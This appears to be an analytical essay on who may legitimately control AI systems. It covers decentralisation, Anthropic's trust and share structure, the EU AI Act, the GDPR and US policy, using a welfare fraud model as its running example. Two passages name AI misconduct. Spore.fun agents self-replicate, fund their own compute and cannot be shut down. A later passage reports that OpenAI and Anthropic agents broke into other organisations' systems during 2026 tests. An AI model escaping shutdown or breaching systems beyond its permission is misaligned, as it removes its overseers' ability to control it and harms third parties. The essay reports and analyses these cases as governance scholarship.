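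The argument's first premise is that a party may set terms for others only if they agreed to the terms or had a fair say in them. The second is that the operator sets terms for claimants who did neither. It follows that the operator has no right to set those terms. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons defends a principle close to the first premise, arguing that people who take part in an activity, use it or are affected by it ought to control it.

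A libertarian would argue that the company owns its model and may offer it on any terms it likes. Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that ownership is rarely that clear, because developers often build on open-source software, public subsidies and other people's joint work, and sometimes on data that someone acquired unjustly. This reply shows that other people have a claim on the system, but not how large the claim is or whether it entitles them to a vote or only to a payment.

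A bigger difficulty is that neither premise depends on the number of operators, and twenty unauthorised companies have no more right to set terms than one. Dispersing control would help only if it moved the decision to a body in which claimants had a real share. A claimant would have one vote in 200,000 in a council for all twenty agencies, and one in 10,000 in a local council. Both shares are tiny, though a local majority could at least choose a different threshold from its neighbours.

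### The cost of leaving

Singh and colleagues also argue that centralised corporate networks lock users into their platforms. A provider has less to fear from users who can't easily leave. Leaving is also pointless where every provider uses similar systems, as Stone and Mittelstadt observe that banks do.

Such uniformity does more damage than it may seem to. Suppose that a reliable borrower applies to ten banks, and that each bank's model wrongly rejects 5% of reliable borrowers. If the models make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the borrower is

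0.05^10 ≈ 1 in 10 trillion.

If all ten banks use the same model and the same data, it is 1 in 20. Real banks would fall in between, since separate models often learn from similar records.

This is a good argument against everyone using one system, which is different from one party controlling it. Ten independent banks could download the same open-weight model and reject the same people without any central operator. A single operator could also run different models, or offer rejected borrowers a review that ignored the score.

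### Who holds the evidence

Outsiders need information to judge an operator, and the operator usually has most of it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants governments to disclose every AI system without waiting for a request, because they have clear incentives to hide unpopular uses. He sees no democratic justification for "deep secrets", where the public does not know that a system exists at all. He argues that this applies even to intelligence gathering, because foreign states are often more likely than the country's own citizens to find out about the system. According to IHRB, technology companies successfully lobbied for provisions in EU law that keep information about individual data centres' energy and water use from nearby communities.

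*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligent AI are often the people building it, and that they cast themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians" by warning of catastrophe. In O'Sullivan's view, this role conveniently calls for huge investment, little regulation and concentrated decision-making, while drawing attention away from present harms such as the algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers.

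O'Sullivan gives a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to gain. But a self-serving warning can still be correct, so the accusation doesn't show that the danger is small. A real danger may even strengthen the case for outside control, since self-appointed guardians would be handling something that could hurt everyone.

Decentralising control of AI has a mixed effect on secrecy. If twenty operators each keep their own secrets, an auditor has to visit all of them. But an agency that sees only one company's error rate can't tell whether 30 wrongful stops a day is good or bad. If a neighbouring agency gets 8 a day from a rival's model, comparing the two figures helps the first agency judge its own, even if neither company explains anything.

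### Power that nobody can check

The remaining argument against central control applies even if the operator is honest, competent and kind. Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, use the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination as the capacity to exercise arbitrary power over others. On this account, the company still dominates a claimant it treats fairly if it could treat them unfairly tomorrow and nobody could stop it. Good results don't answer this argument, because the objection is to depending on someone's goodwill.

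States can dominate in the same way. Bogiatzis-Gibbons imagines a two-party democracy in which both parties permit illegal surveillance of a minority. Elections there could be technically free and still give that minority no real choice.

Arneson would reject this argument, as would anyone who judges power only by its results. For those who accept it, the argument applies only to arbitrary power. If a court could reverse the threshold and make the company explain it, the company's power would no longer be arbitrary, even though it would still be the only operator. Twenty local managers whom nobody could overrule would each have a smaller territory, but they would dominate their claimants as thoroughly as a single company that nobody could overrule.

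### Anthropic's internal checks

A company might respond by building checks into its own structure, as Anthropic did before it listed its shares in November 2026. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted more than this because the legal form lets directors consider the public without making them directly accountable to anyone but stockholders.

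Anthropic's extra check is a trust with five seats, one of which was vacant when the company listed its shares. The company's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed to sell shares, says the trustees are meant to be independent and have no financial stake. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) says the trust elects four of the company's seven directors. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

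The seven co-founders also own a holding company whose single special share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters and elects the other three directors, so the founders and the four sitting trustees effectively choose the whole board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce the group's vote. Any four founders who agree can win a general vote against every other shareholder. Ordinary shareholders decide only when most of the founders cannot agree, because the special share then follows the split in their votes. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but their shares have no general vote.

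The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then presumably elect the three directors, and the trust would keep its four. The trust's share has no expiry date, but others can change or override its powers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees receive shares that carry votes only on a few specified matters. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an earlier account of the design, called the trust "a kind of modest experiment". It described a safeguard for stockholders that required a supermajority of them, which was to grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

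Neither the founders nor the trustees can fill the board alone, so this is a real but narrow division of power. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a new model was dangerous, their main recourse would be to replace directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that the trust can also block some important decisions. It adds that the company had not disclosed the trust's rules days before the filing. Cohen and Suzor criticised OpenAI's old board for having little formal reason to explain itself, and that criticism partly applies here.

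Anthropic's governance structure protects the company's mission from investors fairly well. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that the founders' extra votes are meant to insulate the company from outside shareholders. The structure does much less for the people the critics have in mind. If a welfare agency used Claude for its fraud checks, a claimant could not vote for any trustee, and could vote for directors only by buying shares that are usually outvoted. The trust is independent of investors' money, but Anthropic created it, and insiders can overrule it if enough of them agree.

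### Nobody to address

Hu and Rong make the opposing case, arguing that decentralisation can stop AI laws from working. These laws rely on somebody being responsible for a system and able to change it. A regulator tells a developer to test a model, or fines a deployer, and expects the system to behave differently as a result. Hu and Rong trace the problem through six layers.

| Layer | Centralised form | Decentralised form |
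|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A company keeps the weights and decides who may use the model | Altered copies circulate beyond anyone's recall |
| Training | One company trains the model in its own data centre | Strangers train a model together over the internet |
| Compute | The system runs at a cloud provider that regulators can find | It runs on an open market in computing power, sometimes inside sealed hardware |
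| Harness (the instructions, tools, memory and guardrails that turn a model into an agent) | The provider fixes it | Anyone can copy and alter it, or the agent alters its own |
| Identity | A named person or company stands behind the system | Nobody can trace a person behind it |
| Ownership | One party can change the system or shut it down | Nobody can override it |

A system does not have to reach the right-hand column in every row. An agent might use openly released weights, run on rented machines in several countries and belong to someone known only by a pseudonym. Each of these makes the others harder to deal with. Hu and Rong call the result a *governance vacuum*, which takes two forms.

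In an *accountability gap*, nobody can find a responsible party. This goes beyond the problem of many hands, in which responsible people do exist. In an *incapacitation gap*, the authorities know who is responsible, but that person can't stop the system. Hu and Rong's example is Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. In 2024 a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, but the program kept processing payments. Some scholars have proposed that AI agents should operate through a company with human owners. This would close the accountability gap by giving people someone to sue, but it would leave the incapacitation gap open because suing the owners would not stop the agents.

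Both gaps appear in Spore.fun, a project whose AI agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens, pay for their own computing and create new agents when their tokens become valuable enough. Hu and Rong report five generations of offspring. The agents run inside sealed hardware, so even the people who launched them can't inspect them, seize their money or shut them down.

Research cited by Hu and Rong found that sanctions on Tornado Cash sharply reduced the amount of money passing through the program, because the businesses around it complied. The code kept running, but the evidence is more mixed than Hu and Rong suggest when they conclude that punishment had no effect on it. A law can therefore reduce harm from a system that it cannot stop, if the system depends on businesses that the law can reach.

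Hu and Rong also overstate how much partial decentralisation matters for ordinary deployments. A welfare agency that downloads an open-weight fraud model and runs it on its own servers has decentralised two or three layers, but a court still knows whom to summon, because the agency has an address, a budget and legal duties to claimants. Their argument is strongest where the deployer is anonymous or has given up the power to intervene, as with Spore.fun.

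Hu and Rong propose building rules into the infrastructure itself. A network could block any agent that lacks a registered identity, or hold a payment until an evaluator has approved the work. Two draft standards for the Ethereum blockchain do roughly this. Hu and Rong say such rules need democratic legitimacy, openness to challenge, transparency and protection against domination, and admit that no existing proposal achieves all four. The rules would give great power to hardware makers, core programmers and standards bodies, which are often less accountable to the public than regulators are. Agents could also move to a more permissive network.

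Singh and colleagues favour decentralisation, but accept that anonymity lets malicious participants poison a shared system without being held accountable. They suggest that a network of well-resourced "super-nodes" should enforce the rules. That may work, but someone has to decide who runs the super-nodes and who can overrule them. Researchers have also found power concentrated among a few participants in nominally decentralised networks.

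### Recalling a faulty system

Suppose that the fraud company discovers a badly chosen variable that wrongly stops 10 payments a day at each of the twenty agencies. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw or repair it within a day, after about 200 wrongful stops. If the agencies run their own copies and take two weeks on average to replace them, the number is

20 × 10 × 14 = 2,800.

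A developer may not know who has a copy of a model once it has released the weights. People can change the model however they like, and nobody can recall the copies. Hu and Rong cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which concluded that input and output filters, usage policies and central monitoring give no reliable assurance after such a release. Models that many strangers train together pose a related problem, because no participant can halt the project alone.

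Probably the best practical argument for central control is that it allows a faulty or dangerous model to be withdrawn everywhere at once. This argument gets stronger as models become more dangerous. A faulty fraud-detection model does limited harm before the last agency replaces it, but if a model could help someone carry out a serious attack, one remaining copy might be enough.

The ability to recall a system is less useful if the operator doesn't notice the fault or would lose money by admitting it. An operator that can repair twenty agencies' models in a day could also break them just as fast with a bad update, whereas agencies that install updates at different times can warn one another. The operator could also threaten to withdraw a working system, which gives it leverage over every agency that depends on that system.

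Withdrawing an AI system does not always undo the harm it caused. Bogiatzis-Gibbons reports that Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but that social work remained automated and social workers did not regain the skills they had lost.

### Competition, public ownership and local authority

Competition is the simplest of several arrangements meant to keep an identifiable operator without letting it set the terms alone. If five companies sell fraud models, an agency can compare them and stop using a bad one, and each company is still easy to sue. But the agency is the customer, so claimants can't switch, and an agency under pressure to save money may prefer the model that stops the most payments. IHRB adds that competitive pressure encourages companies to put speed and control ahead of deliberation with the people affected.

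Public ownership would remove the company's profit motive and give voters some claim over the model. It would also give control of the model to the government, which already stops the payments. Bogiatzis-Gibbons warns that governments have a long record of surveillance outside the law, and that they can make political choices look technical, for example by classifying certain kinds of family as "risky". He therefore requires that even a government's own AI be public, rest on a specific law, and answer to a supervisor independent of the executive. He calls this "weak" democratic control and thinks no current system is likely to meet it.

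His "strong" version covers private systems too. Citizens would mainly decide what uses to permit and, for systems with a large effect, who may use them, where and how. They would not vote on every technical decision. A national citizens' assembly would set the broad purposes of AI, and others would deal with particular sectors. The members of an assembly on the care of older people might represent residents, staff, care-home owners, people who provide care at home and perhaps the companies that sell the software. In a warehouse, workers' representatives could supervise the details of tracking technology under general rules.

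Local authority over use fits the fraud example well. The company could keep building and repairing one model, and so could still recall it, while a claimants' council at each agency decided whether to use it and at what threshold. The council would need real power. IHRB finds that communities near proposed data centres often say that companies consulted them but did not listen, and it recommends Community Benefit Agreements, which turn promises about jobs or the environment into enforceable commitments. It concedes that these agreements work best where a community already has the capacity to bargain. Claimants who have just lost their income may have very little capacity to do so.

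Bogiatzis-Gibbons admits that it is hard to say exactly who is affected, and that this can change quickly. Landlords and taxpayers, as well as claimants, have an interest in the fraud model, and a council of claimants alone might set the threshold so high that the model flagged nobody.

### A community that runs its own system

The most ambitious of these middle positions would have communities govern the infrastructure itself. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *The Dignity-Centric Stack*, proposes cooperatives and assemblies that companies and states may fund but not control. For a system *A* in a community *C*, he sets three threshold conditions:

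- *E*(*A*) ≤ *G*(*C*): the system uses no more energy than the community can supply for itself.
- *K*(*A*) ≤ *U*(*C*): the community's members have, between them, all the skills needed to understand, audit and change the system.
- *T*_dismantle(*A*) ≤ *T*_assembly(*C*): the community can take the system apart in no more time than it needs to hold an assembly and reach a decision.

A cooperative with 100 kilowatts of solar panels and a server that draws 5 kilowatts would meet the energy condition. A data centre that draws a gigawatt would need 10,000 times as many panels.

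The time condition is meant to stop a system from outpacing the people who govern it, but a community can pass the test by deciding more slowly. Suppose a system takes 30 days to dismantle. A community that can decide in 14 days fails, although it would be rid of the system after 44 days. If its assembly took 60 days to decide, it would pass, although removal would take 90 days. A limit on the total time from complaint to shutdown would fit the purpose better.

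The skills condition also has a gap, because it requires only that the necessary experts live in the community, and those experts could become an elite that nobody else can check. Garrido Merchán acknowledges this danger and relies on written rules, delegates whom the assembly can recall, and the right to leave. He also acknowledges that the right to leave is incomplete, because departing members can take their data with them but can't remove what a trained model has already learned from it.

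Garrido Merchán answers the problem of rich funders with two propositions. The first concerns *formal capture*, in which a funder acquires votes or other rights. This cannot happen if each participant has one voice, if contributed money earns no share of the surplus, and if the rules forbid the assembly to accept gifts in return for weaker protections. The conclusion follows almost directly from the conditions, but it doesn't establish that an assembly short of money would obey the rule about gifts, as he acknowledges.

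The second proposition concerns *structural capture*, in which a funder gets its way by threatening to cut off something essential. The community can resist to the extent that it has several replaceable suppliers. If it has five equal suppliers of computing power and loses one, the other four must each provide 25% more. If it has two, the other must double its output, and if it has only one, everything stops. Garrido Merchán sets no numerical limit on a supplier's share. He accepts that a monopoly removes the protection, and that the market for manufacturing advanced chips is close to a monopoly. He has therefore described what independence would require for the hardware that the largest models need, but hasn't shown that anyone can achieve it.

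He also concedes that a voluntary commons could not resist a state determined to override it. A system that people can leave at any time suits sharing health data or running a local assistant, but it does not suit the fraud model, because anyone cheating the benefits agency would leave.

### An outside power

Bovens's definition of accountability requires a forum that the actor does not control, but it does not require many actors. One company with a known address is easier to question than a thousand anonymous ones.

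Bogiatzis-Gibbons draws on the Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen, who wanted a "control" branch of government separate from the executive and the legislature. Sun thought legislators would either impeach officials too often when a rival party held the presidency or never impeach them at all. Taiwan adopted part of the idea in its Control Yuan. In Sun's scheme, the control branch can audit the government, censure and impeach officials, and order corrections. A similar body for AI could stop a system, restrict its use or order changes to it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons does not expect other countries to rewrite their constitutions, and suggests an agency whose board the legislature appoints and can remove only for good cause.

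Such an agency would need more than the power to publish criticism, which the fraud company could ignore. If the agency could overrule the company's threshold, control of the rules would already be decentralised. Accountability therefore needs some division of power over the rules, but not dispersed ownership, computing or weights.

Dividing the industry among more companies may still help keep an outside regulator strong. IHRB's account of lobbying over data centres suggests that large companies can influence the rules meant to bind them. Dependence on one supplier can also weaken a regulator. If all twenty agencies relied on one company and had dismissed the staff who used to check claims, a regulator would hesitate to order the model shut down, because 200,000 people might go unpaid while the agencies looked for a replacement. If a second supplier were ready to take over, or the agencies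 still had enough caseworkers, the regulator could give that order and expect the agencies to keep working.

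## What laws already require

A regulator can order a fraud model shut down only if a law gives it that power. Laws also show which of the four conditions legislators can turn into duties that a particular party must meet and another can enforce. The most detailed attempt is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices and places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include software that sorts job applications, scores borrowers or controls access to essential public services. Annex III of the Act, which lists such uses, includes systems that authorities use to revoke or reclaim benefits, so the agency's fraud model very likely counts as high-risk. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

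The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It kept most of the duties below but postponed many of them.

### Oversight as a duty of design

The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The developer either builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to adopt. The overseer must be able to:

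- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The abilities listed in Article 14 come close to what Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs. The last two give the overseer causal power, while understanding and interpretation give epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias is loosely related to self-control. Nothing in Article 14 corresponds to fitting intentions, which a developer could hardly build into a product anyway. The European Commission's *Article 26* compensates slightly by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with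 the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 requires that oversight be possible, so a caseworker who could override the fraud model but never does would not breach it. It sets no minimum time per claim or maximum caseload, and it does not require anyone to look at each stopped payment. This may be partly because the ability to oversee is much easier to enforce than effective oversight. An inspector can check in an afternoon that an override exists and works, but finding out whether overseers catch errors takes an experiment or a long run of case files.

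The Act specifies how much human review is required only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a name in a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national legislators can lift this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are presumably among the main users of these systems, so the exemption can apply in some of the places where a wrong match does the most damage.

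The 2026 amendments also softened deployers' related duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. Deployers now only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the stricter rule in Article 26 still covers people who oversee high-risk systems.

### Information and explanation

The Act requires different disclosures to different audiences. Article 13 requires the developer to give the deployer instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and the oversight it needs. Article 26 requires the deployer to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and public authorities must register their use of one in an EU database. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus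 on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that most of the database is open to the public, but entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a closed section.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless that is obvious, and to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that machines can detect. Developers of systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, some AI-written text on matters of public interest, and the use of systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric traits.

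Article 50 does not cover the fraud model, which neither talks to claimants nor produces media. If the agency also runs a chatbot, a claimant who asks it about a missing payment must be able to learn that the chatbot is a machine, but Article 50 does not require anyone to tell the claimant that the fraud model stopped the payment.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions made using AI. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The right applies when a deployer relies on a system's output for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European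 consumer organisation that campaigned for this right, argues that the explanation must be good enough for people to challenge the decision. But Article 86 contains no right to a review, so a person who spots a mistake has to rely on other laws to get it corrected.

It is also unclear how much effect Article 86 can have yet. It formally applies from 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* states, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk start only in December 2027, and the Act exempts most systems already on the market by then. A deployer that receives a request today could plausibly reply that its system is not yet legally high-risk.

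### Where the AI Act requires consent

Suppose the company wants to try an early version of the fraud model on 500 real claimants before selling it. Under Articles 60 and 61, it must submit a plan to the national authority. In most cases, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not object within 30 days. The company must then obtain freely given, informed consent from each claimant. It must tell them the purpose and length of the test, how to have the system's output reversed or disregarded, and that they can leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. The test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Police may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm anyone and they must delete the data.

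Once the test ends and the agency puts the finished model into service, Article 61 no longer applies, and the agency doesn't have to ask the 10,000 claimants for consent. This makes more sense as a safety rule than as a condition for legitimate power over people. An untested system is riskier, and a trial can rely on volunteers, whereas a fraud check cannot. If consent is what makes such power legitimate, it would seem to matter more after the test, when the system affects more people for longer.

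Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban applies to developers if making such images is the system's purpose, or if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images. The amending regulation's preamble adds that a system meant to make them must come with a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

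Here the law protects an affected person who may never have used the system. Individual consent works well because each image shows a particular person, whose refusal deprives others of nothing they were entitled to. Applying the same rule to a fraud threshold would raise the unanimity problem, because everyone affected by the threshold would have to agree to it.

### The delay and its critics

The high-risk duties, including those in Articles 13, 14 and 26, were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in Annex I products, the start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

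The European Union says it postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. The law firm Cooley explains that companies would have had to prove compliance without finished benchmarks. The European Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were available. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so at least slow work on standards cannot postpone the duties again without a vote.

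That is a reasonable case for delaying rules on accuracy or robustness, where "good enough" needs a technical definition, but a poor one for delaying the duty to tell a claimant that a model exists, which takes one sentence on a form. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, similarly asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. In November 2025, more than a hundred civil society groups had protested against the wider package of digital reforms, calling it a historic rollback of rights.

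The delay also has a permanent effect, because each month of it added more systems that are exempt from the high-risk duties. Under Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the starting date only if their design later changes significantly. The preamble to the amendments extends this exemption to new copies of the same type and model. If a company sold its first copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027, a bank could buy an identical one in 2029 and never come under the high-risk duties.

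Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, rather than an open-ended grace period. The 2024 Act already contained this date, and it is better read as a limit on the exemption for older systems than as a new deadline for all high-risk systems meant for public authorities, which is how Cooley lists it. The agency's existing fraud model, if left unchanged, could run without complying until August 2030, while a new type of model that reached the market in 2028 would have to comply at once. If the existing model wrongly stops 30 honest claimants a day, that is about 40,000 more wrongful stops before Article 14 binds anyone involved, though nobody can say how many of them better oversight would prevent.

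### The Commission's powers and the research exemption

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, developers of the most advanced models must notify it of those models and assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model and require corrections. Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

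The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office further powers over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office can order access to a system, inspect offices, make a company's commitments binding, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance. Before ruling against a company, it must send preliminary findings and respect the company's right to defend itself. It must also publish its decision. This process is close to accountability as Bovens defines it, with information followed by debate and then judgment. National authorities still supervise ordinary deployers such as the welfare agency.

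The AI Office's first targets are OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer of 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report the story, in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and formally requested information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open as early as December.

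*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) both report a dispute over whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. On a plain reading, this exclusion would cover an unreleased model that escapes from a test.

The same paragraph says that "testing in real world conditions" is not excluded. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An accidental escape fits that definition badly, even if it leads to a break-in at a real company.

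A better argument against the exemption is that some duties begin before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Those duties would make little sense if the Act exempted everything before release. Under the companies' reading, a developer could keep a dangerous model outside the Act by not releasing it. The exemption also does not apply if the model was already on sale when the test took place.

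Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said of the inquiry that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The Act contains no duty that direct for general-purpose models. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so the Commission will have to rely on the rules for systemic risk and security.

### Consent and automated decisions under the GDPR

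The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and governs much of what the AI Act postpones. Consent is one of its six legal grounds for using personal data. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people can withdraw it at any time. The preamble states that consent is unlikely to be free when a public authority asks for it, because of the imbalance of power. A welfare agency would therefore normally rely on its legal duties instead, and could score a claim even if the claimant refused.

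Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, people can still insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

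In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for deployers to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each score. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted the data, calling this a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank would be unable to. By the same logic, the fraud company would struggle to argue that only the welfare agency makes the decision if the agency stops every payment above the threshold.

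In February 2025 the court ruled on what such companies must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a mathematical formula would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, a regulator or court must see it and weigh the interests on both sides. The ruling therefore addresses the problem of secrecy and partly addresses that of complexity.

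AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, expects Article 86 of the AI Act to add little to these rights, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide an equivalent. It will probably be used mainly where a person actually makes the decision with a model's help. If a caseworker weighed the evidence before each payment was stopped, Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply, but Article 86 could.

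Regulation 2026/1744 did not amend the GDPR. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would reword Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The three exceptions would stay the same, so banks and online sellers would gain more from the change than the welfare agency.

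### The United States

American federal law has no counterpart to the AI Act, and the government controls the most advanced models through executive action. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

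If that is right, American developers no longer set the terms of release alone. But the government's new power is hard to call legitimate by the standards discussed so far. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the government would not disclose how the framework works. A developer who is refused permission under an unpublished standard is in much the same position as Lazar's passer-by, who takes orders from a constable with no proof of appointment.

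Federal agencies' own use of AI has clearer rules. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced its 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, with M-25-21. Agencies had a year to either apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, trained human overseers, and a timely human review and appeal where appropriate. M-25-21 dropped M-24-10's requirements that agencies notify people whom an AI-assisted decision harmed and, where practicable, let them choose a human instead. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, and such memoranda generally give the public no right to sue.

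On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced systems and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

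Cohen and Suzor argued that challengers need a rule to appeal to, and the plaintiffs have had to use California's general law against unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, though California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to fight the practice. The plaintiffs will find it harder to persuade a judge that a risk to everyone is an unfair *business practice*, and that a court rather than a legislature should halt an industry.

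### Shared control and collective consent

None of these laws requires a developer to share ownership, distribute its computing or release its weights, though the AI Act's exemption for some open-source systems may encourage openness. The laws also do not require a whole population to agree before a system is deployed.

A few provisions divide control over the rules. When police use face recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect, Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires approval from a judge or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. Police must request approval beforehand or within 48 hours, but they don't need it to first identify a potential suspect from objective facts. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data. The AI Office's power to order corrections has a similar effect on developers.

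The GDPR also comes close to requiring democratic authorisation when a welfare agency wants a model to stop payments with no human involved. The agency can't claim that a contract makes this necessary, and it can hardly rely on consent, so it needs the exception for decisions authorised by law. In practice, this means a legislature has to permit the arrangement, but legislators don't have to approve the threshold for stopping payments or the supplier, and claimants don't have to agree.

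Workplace law can go further. The AI Act only requires employers to inform workers, but it lets member states give them more protection. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the elected works council before introducing technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. So the law can make collective consent an enforceable requirement, at least for a group with known members, elected representatives and a way to break a deadlock. The agency's claimants have none of these, and neither does the public as a whole in its dealings with a model developer.

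| Condition | Binding duty | On whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I); 2 August 2030 for public authorities' older systems |
| Human oversight | GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make significant decisions by machine alone | May 2018 |
| Human oversight | M-25-21 | US federal agencies with high-impact AI | April 2026 |
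| Transparency | AI Act, Article 50 | Developers and deployers of chatbots, synthetic media and some biometric systems | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by older systems |
| Transparency | AI Act, Articles 13 and 26 | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Same dates as Article 14 |
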